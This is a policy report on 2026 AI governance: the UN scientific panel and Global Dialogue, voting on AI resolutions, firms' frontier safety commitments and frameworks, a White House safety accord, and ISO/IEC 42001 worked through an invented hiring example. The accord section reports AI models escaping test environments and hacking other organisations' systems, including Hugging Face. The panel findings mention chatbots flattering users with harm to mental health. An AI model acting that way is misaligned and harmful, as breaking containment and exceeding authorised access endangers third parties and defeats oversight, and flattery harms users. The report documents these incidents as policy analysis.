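More than 2,600 people were candidates for the AI panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). When the final list reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre in Brussels, reports that 117 members voted in favour and that the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

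The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the vote and asked that developing countries have a fair role in governing AI. Spain argued that no state could build the necessary governance alone.

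The panel cannot regulate anything, and its terms forbid it to prescribe policy, so the American objection misdescribes it. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what comes later, because an authoritative UN account of AI's dangers would make it easier to argue for international rules. The United States had not forced a vote on resolution 79/325 six months earlier.

Other governments worried about the panel's independence. Ukraine abstained, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and helped run a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

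The panel presented its first report in July. The day after the Dialogue ended, Tech Policy Press published an article by Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) includes the article in its reading list.

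Secretary-General António Guterres promised "independent and impartial assessments" when the Assembly appointed the panel. The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, saying these would politicise the evidence. That protects the panel from one kind of pressure, but a report without recommendations can still be biased in what it covers and whom it cites. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. It doesn't specify which conflicts disqualify a member or require the UN to publish the disclosures, so outsiders may be unable to check a member's independence.

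### What the panel found

The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the members completed the report in three months, which is little time for 40 people to review such a large field.

According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's central argument is that policymakers need scientific evidence but may find it too late to act once the evidence is clear. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. It estimated that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter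 users and severe harm to mental health.

According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel also identified a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous agents. This is close to the concern behind the Seoul thresholds, since enforcing a limit on a capability requires measuring it.

Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants saw growing agreement about AI risks across international forums, partly because the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* identify similar problems. But Bengio chairs both, so their findings are not fully independent.

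### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Global Dialogue brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. It makes no decisions. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary in their own name.

Some negotiators had wanted a stronger outcome. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), from a civil-society project that followed the talks, traces how the drafts changed. The June 2025 draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. By July, a negotiated declaration had replaced it. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas".

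El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects; gaps in access and capacity; safe AI and the compatibility of governance approaches; and human rights and oversight.

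The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most of the other groups put safety first. People chose whether to write, so the submissions can't be read as an opinion poll. The governments' ranking is still easy to understand, since most of them represent countries that buy AI from elsewhere and fear being left behind.

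The two priorities are also less opposed than the ranking makes them look. A government needs computing power and trained staff to check a model for dangerous abilities, and most governments have little of either. Capacity-building would help safety if it paid for evaluators, but it could just as easily pay only for faster adoption.

The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres called for a global system of governance and renewed his appeal for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's mandate.

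The Dialogue's formal output is the co-chairs' summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

1. AI has great promise, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills decide who can develop and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
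3. Human rights, and above all the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life.
4. Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring different approaches together.

Safety is not a separate area, although it was part of one theme and most groups outside government ranked it first. The summary reflects the governments' ranking more than anyone else's.

The agreement on human rights is also weaker than the summary suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law. Türkiye, Japan, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights. The paper considers universal access to AI the one theme on which the UN might get real commitments.

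Assessments of the Dialogue were fairly positive. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) called it a rare opportunity at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* praised the co-chairs but asked for a larger role for underrepresented groups next time. Some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion found the debate abstract. Chatham House saw the most value in a proposed "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and might help countries develop shared safety baselines.

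The Dialogue's second session will be in New York in May 2027. The Assembly will then review the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens that September, and may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Resolution 79/325 describes the Dialogue as annual but schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions.

### The autumn 2026 session

According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president counted 128 delegations that raised AI in their speeches in September, up from five delegations four years earlier.

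Despite this interest, states did not reach agreement. In late November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives 47 abstentions, while Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

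The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue. Its sentence on human rights, as Kommersant quotes it, closely follows the American resolution of 2024. The opponents objected largely to procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun, and Britain objected to the lack of consensus. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything.

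The EU and Britain had supported the panel in February, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The vote therefore does not show that the 57 opponents have turned against the UN's new bodies. But consensus has become harder to get, even for a text that asks very little of anyone.

### What the resolutions change in practice

The clearest change is that the panel and the Dialogue exist. The panel's members have a mandate until February 2029, and no single host can redirect the panel the way France and India redirected the AI summits. Neither body has much money. Support must come from "existing resources and mandates", and travel funds for poorer countries depend on voluntary contributions. Zambia, an original sponsor of the American resolution, abstained on the Russian draft because developing countries had no secure funding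 to take part in the second Dialogue.

The resolutions have also spread a common vocabulary. All four use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the first three give an identical list of stages in an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The wording has converged, but a government could have supported all four without testing a model, passing a law or paying for anyone else's computing power. The resolutions place no new duties on frontier developers either.

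The panel is probably the most useful part for safety. It plans a brief on how well governance instruments work, which could compare company pledges with standards for every UN member. Most governments could not easily produce such a comparison themselves, and many would trust the panel's more than one from a company or a rival power. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization may compete for the same audience.

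The "common understandings" due in 2027 are the best chance to ask states for something more specific. Governments could agree that developers should test the most capable models for a short list of dangers before release, and ask standards bodies to work on the testing methods. Resolution 78/265 already encourages testing before deployment, so governments would only have to name the models and the dangers. But they chose "common understandings" after failing to agree even to negotiate a declaration, and the November vote suggests that the talks will be difficult.

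## What have AI firms promised, and have they kept it?

AI firms have made more specific promises about dangerous models than governments have. In May 2024, 16 of them promised to set limits on the risk their models may pose, and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. Ten of the 16 have published the safety policies they promised. But the policies leave most of the important decisions to the firms, and some firms have since loosened theirs.

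### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in the AI policy database AGORA, lists the original signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu AI (China). The Chinese government signed neither of the two texts that governments agreed in Seoul.

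Each firm promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. This is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The firms also accepted eight commitments, grouped under three outcomes.

**Outcome 1: firms identify, assess and manage risks**

- **I. Risk assessment.** Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Firms should consider the model's capabilities, how people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations.
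- **II. Thresholds.** Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to them. Firms should take advice from trusted actors, explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations.
- **III. Mitigations.** Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting its unreleased weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.
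- **IV. Stopping.** Set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they assess that the remaining risk stays below it. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V. Improvement.** Keep investing in their ability to do all this, and take into account best practice, international standards and science.

**Outcome 2: firms are accountable**

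- **VI. Governance.** Adhere to items I–V, with assigned roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

**Outcome 3: firms are appropriately transparent**

- **VII. Publication.** Publish how they are implementing the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share more detail privately with trusted actors such as their home governments.
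- **VIII. Outside involvement.** Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the firm's adherence to it.

Item IV is stronger than anything states have promised, because keeping it could require a firm to give up a product. But the firm chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, so a firm that never wants to stop can set a very high threshold or conclude that its safeguards work. The signatories did accept one useful constraint, that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This rules out a threshold defined only as "unacceptable risk".

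Item VIII is much weaker. A firm that lets no outsider near its models can comply by saying so.

The commitments refer to international texts twice, without naming any. Under item II, thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". The treaties on biological and chemical weapons are arguably relevant, but they don't specify how much help with a pathogen is too much for an AI model to give. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul could have filled this gap, but no later summit text contains them. The "international standards" in item V could include ISO/IEC 42001, but a firm can take a standard into account without adopting it.

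Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, was pleased that so many leading companies had signed and particularly welcomed the promise to halt. He added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

### Who published a framework?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by the time of the Seoul summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models and helped to popularise the frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four published frameworks that September, including one from Magic, a start-up that makes coding models. METR's March 2025 edition counted twelve. Most therefore appeared in the months around the Paris deadline, which suggests that the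 deadline worked.

Four more companies joined the commitments after Seoul, bringing the total to 20 signatories, but METR's December 2025 edition still counted twelve frameworks. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

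The published frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR checked all twelve for a set of common elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
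| Stated timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards, accountability and a process for updates | 12 | – |

Items II and IV of the Seoul commitments correspond roughly to the first three rows. Only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This count is slightly harsh because the commitments allow firms to define thresholds by estimated risk or deployment context as well as by capability. It is also generous because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how strict it was.

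OpenAI and Meta both have thresholds for METR's purposes, but the wording affects what each firm has promised. For biological weapons, OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival had already released a model that could teach a novice to make a known pathogen, a new model that gave the same help would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because the year of comparison is fixed. It might not cross Meta's, because the help would no longer be unique. Meta's commitment may therefore become easier to keep as other firms release more dangerous models.

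### How strong are the frameworks?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same twelve companies on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each score. They work or worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI firms' risk management.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The study also calculated that a firm matching the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. This is probably the most useful number in the study, since it is evidence against the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, as at least one competitor has already made each of them.

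The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the combined best practices would earn 75 percent. Seven of the twelve firms scored zero on internal audit. Firms have the least excuse in governance, because banks and airlines have long known how to run internal audits, whereas nobody is sure how to measure the risk that a model will deceive its developers.

These percentages measure firms against the practices of the nuclear industry, not the Seoul commitments, so a firm could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that a document may not reflect what a firm does. They also adapted the benchmark from a proposal that one of them had helped to write.

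Some of the findings bear directly on the Seoul commitments. Every firm scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and the thresholds often rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that outsiders should be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. On pausing development, most firms use phrases such as "may consider", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. Such wording is not really the promise to pause that item IV required.

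### Why have some firms loosened their frameworks?

Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. When a firm doesn't publish its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or is lowering its standards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made two of the most important changes, and both gave reasons involving their competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework letting it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

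Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the earlier promise to halt training if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version also added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. METR's table predates this change, so the count of six firms with all three elements is now too high if it should include only firms that promise to halt whatever their competitors do.

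Anthropic's argument is reasonable up to a point, since a developer that stops alone gives up its influence over the technology and may not delay a dangerous capability by much. But all the leading Western developers made the Seoul promise together, and if each of them kept it, none would have to stop alone. However, no firm can check whether its rivals will keep the promise, and nobody else was assigned to check. A conditional promise is also of limited use to the public, because some competitor nearly always appears less careful.

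The Seoul text does not settle whether these changes broke the commitments, and no body has authority to interpret it. The signatories reserved the right to let their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" evolve, provided that they explain the changes publicly. On a lenient reading, this covers everything, including the promise to stop. On a stricter reading, a firm may change how it decides to stop but must still keep that promise. The stricter reading makes more sense, because otherwise the firms promised little more than to announce what they had decided.

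### Pledges through the G7, China and New Delhi

None of the later pledges repeats the promise to stop at a threshold.

| Pledge | Who made it | What they mainly promised | Promise to stop at a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 firms, later 20 | A published framework with thresholds and safeguards | Yes |
| Chinese AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | 17 Chinese firms at first | Safety teams, testing, security and transparency | No |
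| Hiroshima reporting framework, February 2025 | Any developer that chooses to report | Public answers about how it applies the G7 code | No |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | 13 global and Indian developers | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 firms | Internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | No |

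The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI Process. The code contains eleven actions, one of which is to help develop international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate. Developers report how they carry out the actions by answering a questionnaire, called the reporting framework. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. In the first round, in 2025, 20 organisations took part. The framework was updated under the G7 process in May 2026.

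The OECD questionnaire makes firms easier to compare than the Seoul frameworks do, because every firm answers the same questions, while each organises its Seoul framework in its own way. But the OECD does not check or grade the answers, and a firm can meet the reporting requirements by accurately describing a poor testing programme.

The Chinese commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry association with close ties to the government. The signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, promised to set up safety teams, test models with simulated attacks before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. Much of this matches the good practices that Western firms agreed to in Seoul. The largest difference is that the Chinese firms did not promise to publish thresholds. Zhipu AI signed both texts, so it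 still has to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments.

In the New Delhi commitments, developers agreed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings, which could help people whose languages AI models handle badly. Neither promise requires a firm to test for severe risks, though testing in more languages has some value for safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

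### Did firms keep their earlier promises to the White House?

American firms had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including testing by outside experts, protection of model weights and ways to identify AI-generated content. The Seoul signatories affirmed nearly the same list as "current best practices", so the record on the 2023 pledges is also some evidence of whether the signatories are keeping their commitments.

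*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the signatories on a rubric, using public information about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The top six were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Each scored at least 60 percent.

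These figures are much better than SaferAI's, mostly because they measure whether firms publicly did what they said, while SaferAI compared firms' policies with those of dangerous industries. A firm can score well on the first measure by making modest promises. A low score on the 2023 commitments may mean only that a firm didn't publicize what it did, since the study relied on public information. The commitments were often worded so vaguely that the researchers had trouble determining what would count as keeping them.

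The study's main criticism was that the White House collected the pledges but created no mechanism to monitor them or inform the public about progress. Asking each company for a yearly report would have taken little effort, and outsiders would have known much more two years later.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in Seoul, did not sign the accord.

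Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports the document's wording at length. Each company committed to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls** that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
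2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The firms also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

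The sentence about hacking was a response to recent events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had disregarded staff's security concerns months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

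All three firms had published frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic had the best scores in the two compliance studies. A good score for published policies is evidently a poor predictor of whether a company will contain a model during a test or act on a warning from its staff. The incidents don't prove that the frameworks were useless, since none of the frameworks included a promise that tests would never go wrong.

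#### What must the firms do, and by when?

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed to some on 3 December 2026, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
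| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and schedule for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board, which will review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The December list names SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in place of xAI. The last commitment is softer than the others because the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan points out that no date is set for the audits themselves. A board could therefore review compliance in January before the auditor it hired a month earlier has found anything.

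Even so, these are the most definite deadlines frontier developers have accepted since the Paris deadline for frameworks. By early January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who it has hired.

#### What will the auditors check against?

The accord names no external standard for the audit, such as ISO/IEC 42001, and the December deadlines don't add one. The auditor has to determine whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a company's only control against biological misuse is a filter meant to block a short list of words, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended as long as it blocks those words.

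The accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence means and how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. One of her examples is an evaluator reviewing controls it helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from strict rules about who can do the work, but she is right about the gap. Two companies could both keep the promise while hiring auditors of very different quality and giving them very different amounts of access.

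Existing schemes could fill part of the gap. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's internal controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1, which involves technical tests of AI agents, with new tests every quarter. The six firms could agree on a common standard at the regular meetings they have promised to hold. Until they do, their audit results won't be comparable.

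#### Is the accord an advance on Seoul?

The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on outside checks. In Seoul, the firms only had to explain whether outsiders were involved, and now six of them have promised to pay an outsider to check. The board committee is also new, and it addresses the weak governance that SaferAI found. The accord is weaker than Seoul on limits. It requires companies to fix problems, but it sets no thresholds and doesn't commit them to withholding a model they can't make safe.

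Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump's explanation was that models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. This is a poor argument for self-regulation, because the accord relies on an outside auditor to do roughly that.

Others disagreed about how much the firms had conceded. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step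 towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the risks.

The earlier pledges give some support to both sides. Firms published frameworks when they had a deadline, and the largest ones did much of what they had told the White House they would do. But competition has weakened their promise to stop, which would have demanded the most of them. An auditor can do little about that unless the firm has first committed to a limit.

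The accord directs the auditors' reports to the board committee and does not require the companies to publish them. But all six companies also signed the Seoul commitments, and in item VIII they promised to explain publicly how outsiders help to assess their risks and their adherence to their frameworks. If they take that promise seriously, each should at least disclose who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine and which standard, if any, the audit uses.

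## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require of an organisation?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to write down how it will manage its AI, follow what it wrote, check that it did so and fix what went wrong. But the organisation decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reprints the full text of ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as an Indian standard, and Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) lists it as a European standard dated 18 March 2026. The same requirements apply to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, from a frontier developer to a small firm that buys a chatbot.

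### The plan-do-check-act cycle

ISO (2023) describes the method as plan-do-check-act, a cycle that managers have long used for quality control. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which fit the cycle roughly like this:

| Stage | Clauses | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 Context, 5 Leadership, 6 Planning | Sets the scope, policy and responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, and chooses controls |
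| Do | 7 Support, 8 Operation | Provides staff, training and records, and carries out the plan |
| Check | 9 Performance evaluation | Monitors, audits itself and reports to top management |
| Act | 10 Improvement | Corrects failures and removes their causes |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause numbers, titles and core definitions as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, so an organisation can run several management systems as one. The logistics company TVS SCS UK did this when it introduced an AI assistant for its staff. It began by mapping ISO/IEC 42001 to its existing systems, including an information-security system that scored risks by likelihood and impact (*TVS Sidekick*, 2025). A company with such systems already controls its documents and audits itself, so the main additions are the AI impact assessment and the list of AI controls.

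An invented example shows how the clauses work together. An engineering firm with 200 employees receives about 3,000 job applications a year. It buys a screening tool from a supplier, and the tool's AI model scores each application and shortlists roughly the top fifth. Recruiters then choose whom to interview from the shortlist.

### Context and leadership (clauses 4 and 5)

Clause 4 requires an organisation to determine its role for each AI system, since developers and users need to control different things. The organisation must also identify the issues and "interested parties" that matter to its use of AI, and document the scope of its management system. It must determine whether climate change is relevant, a requirement that ISO includes in all its management-system standards.

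The engineering firm uses the tool but did not develop it. It defines the scope as "use of the screening tool for all vacancies, from receipt of an application to the shortlist". This leaves out the chatbot its sales staff use. The standard allows this because an organisation sets its own scope, but it must consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties when doing so. Anyone who relies on the firm's claim to follow ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore read the scope first.

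The firm's interested parties include applicants, recruiters, the supplier and the equality regulator. Applicants want fair treatment, and many would like to know why the firm turned them down. The firm decides to address fairness but not to explain each rejection. Clause 4 permits this too, since the organisation determines which of the parties' requirements it will address. The law may still require the firm to give explanations.

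Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign roles. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose and provide a framework for setting objectives. It must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the AI management system.

The engineering firm's managing director signs a two-page policy stating that AI may help recruiters but may not make the final decision to reject anyone. She puts the head of human resources in charge of the system. Top management must ensure that the system achieves its intended results, so handing the whole matter to the IT department would not be enough.

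### Impact assessment (clause 6)

Clause 6 contains most of what is specific to AI. It requires an impact assessment, a risk assessment and a plan for treating the risks.

The impact assessment covers how an AI system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but doesn't have to publish it. Every AI system within the scope needs an impact assessment, though a spam filter's could be very short. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes the assessment as a duty for systems with high potential impact, but the clause contains no such limit.

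The engineering firm tests the tool on last year's applications. The tool shortlists 20 percent of applicants with an unbroken work history, but only 12 percent of those with similar experience and a gap of more than six months. Many people with gaps have been raising children, caring for relatives or recovering from an illness. The impact assessment records four main points:

- **Harm to individuals:** people with gaps lose a chance of a job and never learn why.
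- **Foreseeable misuse:** recruiters may treat the score as a verdict, or managers may start using the tool for promotions.
- **Effect on society:** if many employers buy the same tool, the same people could be turned away everywhere.
- **Benefit:** applicants get an answer in three days instead of three weeks.

A separate impact assessment is useful because the risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives. Wrongly rejecting an applicant who never complains may not affect those objectives, so a risk assessment alone could easily miss the harm to the applicant.

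### Risk assessment (clause 6)

The organisation must set risk criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard sets no scale or limit for these criteria, but it requires a method that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". The organisation must consider consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimate a realistic likelihood where it can, and compare the resulting level of risk with its criteria.

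The engineering firm rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them:

| Score | The firm's rule |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Acceptable |
| 8–12 | Acceptable only with controls in place and the managing director's approval |
| 15–25 | Not acceptable |

The firm records the risk as "the tool unfairly screens out applicants with career gaps". It rates the likelihood at 4, because its own test showed the pattern, and the impact at 4, because a wrong rejection can deny somebody a job and expose the firm to a discrimination claim. Multiplying the two gives 16, so the firm can't use the tool as it stands.

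Clause 6 also requires objectives, which should be measurable if practicable. The firm's objective is for applicants with gaps to reach the shortlist at least 80 percent as often as similar applicants without them. In the test, the figure was 60 percent.

### Risk treatment and Annex A (clause 6)

The organisation then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a rule, a check or a technical filter. The firm could drop the tool or ask the supplier to change it, but it chooses human review. When the tool would reject an application with a gap of more than six months, a trained recruiter reads the application and can add it to the shortlist.

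This is more precise than many promises of human oversight. *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), found that writers often call for oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. The firm has specified all three, although the standard didn't require it to. The relevant control only requires an organisation to set and document objectives for responsible use. The idea of reviewers who can override the system comes from the guidance.

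With the review in place, the firm lowers the likelihood to 2, which brings the score to 8. The managing director approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk, as clause 6 requires of the "designated management".

The organisation must also compare its controls with Annex A, a list of 38 reference controls, to verify that it has not overlooked a necessary one.

| Area of Annex A | Controls | Example |
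|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data a system uses |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 System life cycle | 9 | Set criteria for testing a system |
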